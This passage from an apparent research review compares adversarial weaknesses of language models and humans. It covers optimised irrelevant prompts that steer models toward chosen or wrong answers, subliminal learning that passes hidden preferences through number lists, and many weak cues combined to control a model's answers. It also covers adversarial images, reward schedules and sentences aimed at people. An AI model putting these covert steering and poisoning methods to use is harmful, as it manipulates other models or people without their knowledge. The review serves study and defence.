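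The researchers also tested the murder mysteries prompt on the smallest model, adding one part at a time. The required answer format alone gave results close to chance, and the full prompt scored highest. Some additions lowered the score, and the benchmark's test set is small, so the contribution of each part is uncertain. A simpler experiment would add the instruction "answer briefly" to the standard prompts and raise the limit on answer length. If the irrelevant prompts still scored higher, the case for an unexplained effect would be much stronger.

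### Steering towards a chosen answer

Batorski and colleagues also used the search to make models choose the first option in multiple-choice tests, whether or not it was correct. On three benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option at least 99% of the time with the irrelevant prompts the search selected, compared with 89% to 92% when told outright to always pick it. The irrelevant prompts worked better than the direct command in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. This behavior cannot be a side effect of shorter answers.

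But the prompts contain strong hints about what the model should do. The researchers told the generator to suggest the first option without naming it. One resulting prompt describes a cave where only the first breath is visible, and where only the first in a sequence of options has any presence. Many people would take the hint. With the gibberish versions, which had no such story, Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option only 57% of the time, so the story's meaning evidently matters. The prompts for wrong answers are similar. One tells the model to select the option that feels like a mistake, which is a slightly odd way to request a wrong answer.

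The results for numbers are weaker. On school arithmetic, the researchers tried to make models give answers that were even, prime or below 10. Each pair below shows the share of such answers after a direct command, then after an irrelevant prompt.

| Model | Even | Prime | Below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 71% / 75% | 13% / 14% | 22% / 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66% / 69% | 14% / 15% | 23% / 31% |
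| OLMo-3-7B | 78% / 73% | 17% / 15% | 40% / 35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90% / 69% | 66% / 15% | 78% / 18% |

Batorski and colleagues say that direct commands were usually weaker, but this was true in only 6 of the 12 cases. They also give no figures for models without steering. Many of the correct answers are even or prime, so a model that ignored the prompt would still produce a fair number of both. With the irrelevant prompts, all four models gave prime answers 14% to 15% of the time, despite their very different abilities. We would expect this if the prompts had little or no effect and the figure mostly reflected the questions. The results for the direct command show that Qwen3.5-27B could produce far more primes when it understood the request.

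### Transfer and deliberate use

The researchers tried the prompts they had found for OLMo on other tasks and models. The prompt for school arithmetic scored 90% on OLMo but only 38% on Qwen3.5-0.8B, where a prompt tuned to that model scored 53%. The prompt for medical questions, when used for arithmetic, scored 14% on OLMo and 2% or less on the two smallest models. These scores may be low because prompts for multiple-choice tests generally ask for the letter of an option, and the arithmetic problems have no options.

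Other transfers worked better. Llama scored about 37% on the medical questions with OLMo's two mathematics prompts, close to the 38% it scored with OLMo's medical prompt. This suggests that much of each prompt makes little difference, at least to a small model that does poorly on the questions anyway.

Someone with enough questions and known answers could run this kind of search on a commercial model without seeing its weights. Batorski and colleagues suggest that such prompts could be hidden in material a model reads, but they tested them only as system prompts, which an outside attacker normally cannot write. They also did not examine the models' activations, so we do not yet know what inside a model would make a prompt such as the scribe's improve its mathematics.

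## Number tokens that carry unrelated preferences

Training on irrelevant text can also affect a model. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists came to favour owls too, although no list mentioned an animal. They called this subliminal learning. One proposed explanation is that the vocabulary links certain numbers to certain animals. If so, the right number in a prompt could change a model's preference without any training.

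### How a list of numbers passes on a preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give a teacher model a system prompt such as "You love owls" and have it continue short lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that refers to the animal and train a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. They then ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is. A control student trains on numbers from a copy that had no owl prompt.

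The effect can be very large. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with politicians as well as animals. When asked for a favourite politician, the student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

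The transfer works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, derives a reason for this. Suppose that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs. If a student with the same starting weights learns to match these outputs, its first training step is roughly proportional to JᵀJΔ. The step moves the student towards the teacher if its product with Δ is positive, and

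Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so the first step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. If the student started from different weights, its J would differ and the guarantee would no longer hold.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) shows this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits and had three spare outputs that nobody trained. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's spare outputs, yet it recognised 54% of digits, where guessing would give 10%. In a related test, giving the output layer new random weights reduced the student's accuracy from 64% to 9%.

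The derivation does not directly cover the owl experiment. A teacher that differs from the student only in its owl prompt has the same weights, so Δ is zero and the guarantee is trivial.

### Entangled tokens

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that some tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A teacher model that favours "owl" would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learned to write "087" more often would also come to favour "owl".

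To find the number linked to an animal, the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the animal, asked for its favourite, and picked the most probable number among its unlikely answers. Then they told the model that it loved that number and asked for its favourite animal. With 087, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most likely tokens. With 23, "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for 7. Both methods worked for cats, bears and penguins, and neither worked for dogs, bulls or lions.

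Most animals' partner numbers also appeared more often in lists from the teacher that preferred that animal than in lists from other teachers. When Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. This suggests that unlikely tokens carry part of the preference. But the filter removes all unlikely tokens, so the result doesn't show that the entangled ones are responsible.

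### Overlap in the output vocabulary

Zur and colleagues attribute entanglement to a model having tens of thousands of tokens or more, while its internal vectors have only a few thousand dimensions. A space cannot contain more mutually perpendicular vectors than it has dimensions, so some tokens' unembedding vectors must overlap. A change that raises one token's score then also raises the scores of tokens whose vectors overlap with its own.

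In a two-dimensional example with three tokens, the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "owl", (0.8, 0.6) for a number and (0, 1) for a third token. If the model's final vector is (0, 1), their scores are 0, 0.6 and 1. Moving the final vector to (2, 1), entirely in owl's direction, also raises the number's score, and the three scores become 2, 2.2 and 1. The table shows the resulting probabilities and those for a move of the same length in the number's direction.

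| Final vector | Owl | Number | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the starting point | 18% | 33% | 49% |
| (2, 1), moved towards owl | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| (1.6, 2.2), moved towards the number | 18% | 49% | 33% |

Favouring the owl raises the number from 33% to 47%. Favouring the number raises the owl's score from 0 to 1.6, but the third token's score rises too, and the owl's probability stays at 18%. Overlap between two vectors is the same in both directions, but its effect on probabilities is not. If the final vector moves a small distance δ along owl's vector, the probability of token i changes by about

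Δp_i ≈ δ p_i (u_i · u_owl − Σ_j p_j u_j · u_owl).

A token gains only if it overlaps with "owl" more than the average token does, weighted by probability.

The shortage of space also guarantees only some overlap, not a large one. In 3,600 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√3600, or 0.017. An overlap of 0.8 between the directions for an owl and a number would need another cause.

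### From the number back to the owl

The example explains how a model that favours owls might write a certain number more often, but not why reading that number should make the model favour owls. The number enters the model through its embedding, and many layers process it before the model answers a question about animals. Something in those layers must turn a love of 23 into a preference for cats, and the output vocabulary alone does not explain what that something is.

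If overlap caused the effect, the numbers whose unembedding vectors point in a direction most similar to an animal's should most increase the model's preference for that animal when they appear in the prompt. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested this with 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens in two sizes of Llama 3.1. The average correlation between similarity and preference was 0.19 in the model with 8 billion weights and 0.11 in the one with 70 billion. Correlations of this size account for only about 4% and 1% of the variation.

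The two directions of the effect also matched poorly. The correlation between how much an animal prompt favours a number and how much the number prompt favours the animal was 0.11 in the smaller Llama, 0.08 in the larger, and −0.05 in two small Qwen3 models. A few pairs, such as 23 and cats, could still be strongly linked despite these low correlations. The Qwen3 models split numbers into single digits. If Qwen2.5 does the same, "087" is not a token in its vocabulary, and an overlap between two unembedding vectors cannot fully explain the original result.

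Velmurugan also copied the activations at the answer position from a prompt with one number into a prompt with another. With the copy made halfway through the larger model, the animal scores already mostly followed the inserted activations. In the smaller model, this happened only in later layers. So, at least in the larger model, the number's influence reaches the answer position well before the unembedding. The copied activations might encode a preference for an animal, or only the number, which later layers then convert into a preference.

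Post-training also seems to matter. Chauhan and Shah compared two versions of Llama-3.2-1B with almost identical unembeddings. In the version trained to follow instructions, 18 of 20 animals became more likely after at least one of the number prompts, compared with 1 of 20 in the version that only predicts text, so overlap alone is evidently not enough to produce the effect. But the researchers compared a prompt about loving a number with an empty prompt, and an assistant may name more animals after any mention of love. They suggest, but did not run, a control that mentions the number without love.

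Another worry is that picking the best of about a thousand numbers will always turn up one that seems linked to an animal. *was it owl a dream*, an account of one night's research on Llama-3.2-1B, found that telling the model to love peacocks raised the scores of the top numbers for peacocks by about 9, while the score of the top number for octopuses fell by 0.06. The supposed partners were just the upper end of each animal's distribution. The author calls the results inconclusive. Selection could produce many of the weaker pairs, but it poorly explains a jump from 1% to 90% in the reverse test, which used a different prompt.

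### Subliminal learning without entangled numbers

Entanglement could exist in prompts without causing subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues report that when Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal, the students still acquired the preference. Subliminal learning therefore does not require entangled tokens.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to a small number of "divergence tokens", which occur at points in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving these tokens out of training eliminated the effect. These findings locate the signal but don't explain how different digits come to stand for different animals.

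Blank and colleagues propose that the owl prompt acts much like one fixed vector added to the teacher's activations. They calculated this vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with the owl prompt and with a neutral one. As the student trained on the numbers, its activations shifted in a similar direction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the number lists, almost none of the preference reached the student. Resetting the corresponding direction in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.

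This account also explains why preferences for some animals fail to transfer. Across 16 animals, the more strongly the vector could change the original model's preference, the more strongly the student acquired it (rank correlation 0.75). The account also fits the need for a shared starting model, because different models represent the same concept in different directions. Unlike entanglement, it explains why a student that has learned to love cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. A simple boost to the token "cat" should make that answer more likely too. Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything, since adding it to the original model did not fully reproduce the trained student's love of cats.

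Output geometry matters in some forms of training. Madl trained students on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, with the preferred name removed from the training signal. The students' probability for that name still rose to 40% on average. Editing the name's unembedding vector to remove its overlap with its closest neighbours prevented the rise, while random edits of the same size did not. This is good causal evidence that overlapping tokens can carry a preference. However, the neighbours were often related in meaning, and the students were trained on far more information than a list of numbers.

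Such probabilities can also reveal the preference directly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a small Pythia model learned a preference for bears from its teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. The teacher put tokens for its favourite animal in that top ten over a hundred times as often as the original model did, even though the text contained no animals. Removing the 43 tokens for spellings of ten animals' names from the training signal greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

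### Replications and their limits

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B, but it was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Even in Qwen, students trained on numbers from teachers biased toward elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Training on biased teachers' numbers also damaged Qwen's answers in general. Only about 50% of these students' answers to the animal questions were valid, compared with about 99% of the control's. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a meaningful effect from prompted teachers in only one of four models.

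For most animals, the preference transferred more strongly through single digits than through three-digit numbers such as 087, although Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected single digits to leave less room for a hidden signal. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from neutral ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and they concluded that no specific number produces the preference.

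This is consistent with the finding by Zur and colleagues that each animal's partner numbers are more frequent in its own lists. Suppose a number makes up 1% of a neutral teacher's output and 1.2% of a biased teacher's. A single list of ten numbers is almost no evidence of which teacher wrote it. But ten thousand such lists would contain the number about 1,000 times if the neutral teacher wrote them and about 1,200 times if the biased teacher did, a difference far too large to be chance.

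The effect also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and that it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect in three models trained this way.

How strongly a student shows the preference can also depend on whether the wording around the numbers in training appears again in testing. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's usual system prompt when they trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. With one LoRA setting, the students mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 13% when tested with none. Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects through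 OpenAI's training service. Nobody can check whether the same limits applied there, because OpenAI has not disclosed the service's method and no longer offers it for these models.

### Many weak cues in one prompt

A number that changes a preference could serve as a hidden instruction, but anyone who can write "You love the number 23" in a system prompt can also write "You love cats". A cue is most useful to an attacker when it looks like an ordinary part of the text. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (*Model Hypnosis*, 2026) combined many such cues. In one experiment, they asked Qwen2.5-14B to consider a list of ten animals and then choose between the numbers 5 and 7.

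They tried thousands of random lists and estimated how much each animal, in each place on the list, changed the answer. These effects roughly added up on the scale of log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ β_0 + β_1(s_1) + … + β_10(s_10),

where p is the probability of one of the two answers and β_i(s_i) is the effect of animal s_i in place i. If an undecided model met one animal with an effect of 0.5, it would choose the favoured number 62% of the time. Ten such animals would add up to 5, or 99.3%. The best lists that Boix-Adsera and Tessler found did push the model to 99.3% for either number.

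They got similar results by choosing between paraphrases of a story or by adding typing errors. They also report that the prompts often work on other models. Unlike optimised gibberish, these prompts would not look suspicious to most readers. But the experiments used questions with two possible answers, so they do not show that the method can make a model produce an arbitrary sentence.

### Priming and arbitrary associations in people

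People also connect things that have no logical relation. Seeing the word "doctor" makes "nurse" easier to recognise, an effect called priming, and the number 101 may make someone think of Dalmatians because of the film. These links usually come from experience, and models could learn them from text in the same way. One reader of *was it owl a dream* suggested that "087" is "OWL" spelled in digits. If so, the most famous pair is a visual pun that people could also learn, and a shortage of dimensions does not explain it.

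The effects of some animal lists would make sense to a person too. Boix-Adsera and Tessler asked Qwen2.5-32B whether it is right to harm one to prevent five greater harms. It almost always answered "no" after a list with snow leopards, penguins and red pandas, and almost always "yes" after one with wasps, rats and vipers. A list of unpleasant animals might make people slightly harsher. The choice between 5 and 7 has no such obvious connection to animals, so it is a better candidate for an exploit that works on models but not on people.

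None of these researchers gave people the same prompts. To test this fairly, they could ask one group to think fondly of different numbers and then name a favourite animal, pick out the strongest number-animal pairs, and test those pairs on a second group. People might show small effects because they associate some numbers with films, sports shirts or luck. A change from 1% to 90%, as with 23 and cats, would be obvious even in a group of twenty.

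Subliminal learning is harder to test on people because it depends on the student being an exact copy of the teacher before either learns anything, and no two people have identical brains. If someone studied thousands of numbers written by an owl lover and did not come to love owls at all, that would not show how an exact copy of the writer would respond.

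## Searching for the same kind of weakness in people

People have no known equivalent of an optimised prompt. This is weak evidence that none exists, because researchers can test a language model far more thoroughly than they can test a person. Some researchers therefore search indirectly. They build or borrow a model of human perception or choice, find inputs that exploit it, and try those inputs on people.

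### Why the lack of known cases proves little

Suppose that a small share q of all inputs had a strong effect on a person. The chance of finding at least one of them in N random tries would be

1 − (1 − q)^N.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had each participant classify between 140 and 950 images. If one image in 100,000 had a strong effect, a researcher testing 950 images would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. With a copy of a model, a researcher could feasibly test a million images, which would give a more than 99.99% chance of finding one.

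A search on a model can also use gradients instead of random changes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used images made of 150,528 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. A single gradient calculation shows how changing each number would affect the model's output, and the search repeated this step 200 to 2,000 times per image. Getting the same information from a human viewer by changing one number at a time would take about 150,000 trials for each step.

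Human answers are also noisy. The standard error of a percentage near 50% is 0.5/√n after n trials, so it takes about 2,500 trials to separate a preference of 52% from chance by two standard errors. Changing one number in an image would shift the preference by much less than two percentage points, so detecting the effect would take many more trials.

An indirect search avoids these difficulties, but its failures are hard to interpret. If an input exploits the model but has no effect on people, people may lack the weakness, or the model may not resemble them closely enough. Gaziv and colleagues therefore regard the effects they measured as lower bounds.

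### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to make ten image-recognition networks mislabel them. They expected images that fool many networks to be more likely to fool people too. They gave some networks an extra layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the human eye does. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupted further processing, and then chose between two labels.

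In one test, participants had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to make networks classify it as a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". If the alteration had no effect, they would choose the label it targeted 50% of the time. They chose that label significantly more often for all three pairs (cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage). The bias was significant among the fast answers but not among the slowest third.

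In another test, one of the labels was correct. As a control, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph, so that it changed the picture by the same amount but no longer lined up with it. Each participant was counted once for every pair of labels they worked on, which gave 91 cases. In 61 of them, accuracy was lower with the aligned alteration than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment, and gives an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control. The aligned alterations fooled two networks that had not been used to find them 57% to 89% of the time.

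People who could look for as long as they liked generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that extra processing through the brain's many feedback connections, which these networks lack, may protect people. Alternatively, they suggest, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different images that a search on such networks cannot find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

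The alterations were also large enough to see, changing pixels by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels (40 when neither label was correct), so they may have hidden useful details. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, participants made errors on 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers concede that hidden details may explain part of the original effect. This objection is weaker for the aeroplane test, because losing detail would not favour "dog" over "cat".

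### Guessing what the network saw

A choice between a few labels can also make people and networks seem more alike than they are. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could predict how networks would label a wide range of strange images, including some that look like television static. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. For example, someone who sees an orange blob and has to choose between "basketball" and "chair" can pick the network's label without seeing a basketball. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels in five further experiments, agreement fell to near chance.

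Veerabadran and colleagues later used a design that rules out some of these guesses. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a particular thing. In one experiment, with 389 participants, they altered one version to make networks classify it as a cat, for example, and the other to make networks classify it as a truck. They asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. A general preference for the sharper picture can't explain answers that change with the question.

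No pixel value in these images changed by more than 16 brightness levels, and in the subtlest versions the limit was 2. With all sizes of alteration combined, people's choices followed the alteration 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the subtlest versions, people followed it in 52% of trials, while a network not used in the search did so in 85.3%.

In log-odds, these two figures are

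log(0.52 / 0.48) ≈ 0.08 and log(0.853 / 0.147) ≈ 1.76.

By this measure, the same alteration influenced the network about 22 times as much as it influenced people. Inattentive participants would move the human figure closer to 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

A two-point bias could still matter to someone who can show an image to a million people, since it would turn an even split into 520,000 against 480,000. Many weak influences might also add up, as they did in the animal lists that steered language models. If 25 cues each added 0.08 to the log-odds, together they would move an undecided person from 50% to 88%. But this experiment did not test whether weak influences add up in people.

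The participants also had little else to base their answers on, because they sometimes had to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even with the largest alterations. The alterations therefore biased a nearly arbitrary choice but rarely changed what people thought the picture showed.

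The size of the effect depends partly on which network researchers use to find the alterations. In a further experiment with 396 people, Veerabadran and colleagues compared alterations from two kinds of network. One used attention, as language models do, and the other was a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters. When asked which picture looked more like the target, people chose the one from the attention network about 60% to 63% of the time. That network's alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, and the network relied more on shape, as people do. A better model of human vision might therefore reveal larger effects.

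### Robust networks find much larger effects

Gaziv and colleagues ran their search on networks that adversarial images do not easily fool. Developers make a network robust in this way by altering its training images and teaching it to keep giving the correct label. A search on such a network has to change features that still affect the network's answer, which are more likely to be features that people use.

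The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal, so chance was about 11%. With the largest alterations in the main comparison, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers designed the alterations to make people choose a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time. Alterations of the same size made using an ordinary network did not steer people toward the intended animal. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the alterations disrupted people's answers.

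These alterations were not tiny, however. Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of an alteration δ as

‖δ‖ = √(Σ_i δ_i²),

where δ_i is the change to one of the 150,528 numbers and each number ranges from 0 to 1. They set the limit at 30, while two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. A size of 30 corresponds to a typical change of 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077 per number, or about 20 brightness levels. The subtlest alterations in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues changed each number by at most 2 levels, which helps to explain why their effects were so much smaller.

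People nevertheless tolerate random changes of size 30. This is a poor test of whether human vision is stable in this range, although many researchers had taken it as a sign of stability, because hardly any of a random change goes in the direction that would alter what a person sees. Suppose the boundary between "dog" and "bird" is flat, and noise typically changes each of the image's 150,528 numbers by σ. The noise then has a total size of about σ√150,528 ≈ 388σ, but it typically moves the image only about σ towards or away from the boundary. If 1% of noisy images cross the boundary, the original image must be about 2.3σ from it, so a change aimed straight at the boundary could cross it while being about 170 times smaller than the noise.

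Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, has adversarial examples if it makes some errors on noisy images. People make such errors. This argument is the best general reason to expect every learning system to have weaknesses of this kind, but it does not imply that people and networks are vulnerable to the same images.

It is also debatable whether the participants in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues were wrong. If the search has added a faint beak and wings to a picture of a dog, someone who answers "bird" may be reporting what is now there. Elsayed and colleagues could call their participants' answers mistakes because people with unlimited time still saw the original object. Gaziv and colleagues could test this by also giving people unlimited time and asking whether they see a bird or a dog altered to look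 like one. Their method is still much more efficient than blending in a photograph of the target animal, which, with the same limit on the size of the change, did not raise people's choices of that animal above the baseline.

The same experiment provides some of the clearest evidence that people and machines differ. Small alterations that the researchers made with one ordinary network also fooled a second network of the same type, but hardly affected people. In vision, these alterations come close to being exploits that work only on machines. Robust training removed much of this difference, although an alteration still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as a robust network. At least in these networks, robust training removed many of the weaknesses that people lack and left more of those that people share.

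### Steering choices with well-timed rewards

An exploit can also influence what people do. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person's choices. Training it on real people would have been too slow because it needed so many trials.

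In their first experiment, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face if the choice earned a reward of one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, but it could choose when. It tracked each person's choices and tried to make them prefer one particular square. People chose that square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

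The adversary mostly placed rewards on its preferred square when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Each square had 25 rewards in total. If the person had an 80% chance of choosing the preferred square whenever it carried a reward, but a 10% chance of choosing the other square whenever that one did, they would receive on average 20 rewards from the first and 2.5 from the second.

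Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. The table shows how often each adversary succeeded.

| Adversary trained against | Q-learning | Simulated person | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.4% | 58.1% | – |
| Simulated person | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

People and Q-learning could both be steered with selective rewards, so the general weakness is not specific to people or machines. But each adversary lost most of its advantage against the other learner, so the best way to exploit the weakness differs between them. Similarly, the Go adversary lost most of its strength against programs other than KataGo.

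The participants' choices were reasonable given what they knew. They could not see the rewards they had missed, and the preferred square gave better rewards in the outcomes they did see. Anyone who saw the full schedule of rewards could understand why the effect occurred, which makes it different from the effect of an unreadable prompt.

The effect was much smaller when the adversary had less control and less information. In the second experiment, participants had to press a key in 90% of 350 trials and hold back in the rest. The adversary could only choose when the rare trials occurred, and it received no information about the person's responses. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The increase, from about 2.7% to 3.3% of trials, was statistically reliable but fell far short of control over anyone's behaviour.

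The third experiment was a game about trust. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and with 209 participants it earned significantly more than a partner who returned random amounts. Another tried to make the two players' earnings equal, and with 155 participants it produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the random partner did.

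The greedy adversary returned a lot at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. Fraudsters who pay their early investors do much the same. In this case, the automated search found a kind of manipulation that people already use on one another, rather than a hidden trigger.

### Sentences chosen for their effect on the brain

Only one of these experiments used text, and it measured brain activity rather than decisions. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) searched for sentences that would strongly raise or lower activity in the language network, a set of brain regions that respond to language. They measured blood oxygen, which indicates how active a region is, while five people in a brain scanner read 1,000 varied six-word sentences.

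The researchers gave the same sentences to GPT2-XL, an older language model, and recorded its activations at the last token, halfway through its layers. They then fitted the formula

ŷ = w · h + b,

where h is the vector of activations, ŷ is the predicted brain response, and the weights w and the constant b come from the data. On sentences left out of the fitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the measured responses. Noise in the brain recordings meant that even a perfect model could only have reached about 0.56.

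With this formula, they could search without a scanner. They calculated predictions for about 1.8 million sentences, which would take a person 1,000 hours to read at two seconds each. They then picked the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. The sentences chosen to raise activity included "Turin loves me not, nor will," and those chosen to lower it included "We were sitting on the couch."

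Participants made no choices, so the results are compared with the response to the original 1,000 sentences rather than with a chance level. In three new participants, the first group of sentences raised the response by 85.7% and the second lowered it by 97.5%. When four other people read the sentences in blocks that each contained only one group, the first group raised the response by 12.9% and the second lowered it by 56.6%. The direction was the same in both designs, but the size of the increase evidently depends heavily on how researchers present the sentences and measure the response.

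The method predicted responses to individual sentences less well than these averages suggest. For the original 1,000 sentences, its predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the average response of the three new participants, so they accounted for about 9% of the variation. An attacker who relied on one sentence would therefore have much less control than a researcher who averages over 250.

Tuckute and colleagues also tried something closer to the search for optimised prompts, using gradients to change random sentences into new ones. In two participants, this method raised the response by 57% but failed to lower it. Many of the new sentences resembled lists of words, and the researchers think the formula failed because they had not fitted it to such input. Indirect searches have this problem in general, because their model of people becomes less reliable as they move further from ordinary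 text. An exploit that nobody has noticed might lie in that less ordinary text.

How surprising and how well formed a sentence was strongly affected the brain response. The strange sentences may simply have taken more work to understand. The study shows that a language model can find text with a predictable effect on human brains, but neither result indicates that the readers believed something new, changed their minds or did anything they would not otherwise have done.

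Researchers could combine this method with that of Dezfouli and colleagues to look for a closer equivalent of an optimised prompt. They would record the harmless choices that many people make after reading short texts, such as which of two unfamiliar snacks to try, and train a model to predict them. They would then use the model to search for texts that favour each option, and give new participants either those texts or random ones of similar length and style. If the selected texts praised one snack, the experiment would only show ordinary persuasion. If they had no apparent connection to snacks but still led most readers to choose the intended one, people would have a weakness much more like those of language models.

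## Reverse engineering as a way to find exploits

Researchers can look for exploits in three ways. They can reason from the training task, as McCoy and colleagues did when they predicted that models would decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones. They can search for inputs that produce a chosen output, using gradients or trial and error. Or they can trace a mechanism inside the model and work out which inputs would disrupt it.

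Reasoning from the training task mostly reveals broad tendencies. A search produces an input that works but doesn't show why it works. Tracing a mechanism inside the model takes the most work, but someone who understands the mechanism could in principle describe a whole class of inputs that exploit it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compare tracing with a "guess and probe" strategy, in which researchers guess a mechanism and then test for it. The total effort of guessing is roughly the number of guesses times the effort of each test. Tracing takes a lot of work up front to build tools. After that, if the method works on a prompt, a trained person can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. Lindsey and colleagues expect guessing to become harder as models become more capable.

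### A standard for success

Researchers can easily invent a plausible mechanism for a known behaviour. The evidence for a mechanism is much stronger if they use it to predict a trigger nobody had tried, confirm the cause with an intervention, and remove the effect with a repair that leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact.

A successful prediction shows that the researchers did not just fit their explanation to behaviour they had already seen. The intervention rules out parts of the model that are active during the behaviour but don't produce it. The repair tests whether they have found the whole cause, because the behaviour will persist if another pathway also produces it. Yona and colleagues' work on repeated words comes closest to this standard, although they did not measure how often their new triggers derail a model or how often their repair works.

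### Tracing how a model recognises a name

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Its neurons are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces the neurons with 30 million features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to something people can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

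For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the model's answer. They draw these influences as a graph, remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers check it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

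They used the same method to study how the model decides whether it can answer a question. Outside the usual chat format, they gave it the beginning of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it continued with "Pickleball". It apparently had no information about him and guessed, as training on text encourages a model to do. When asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of him.

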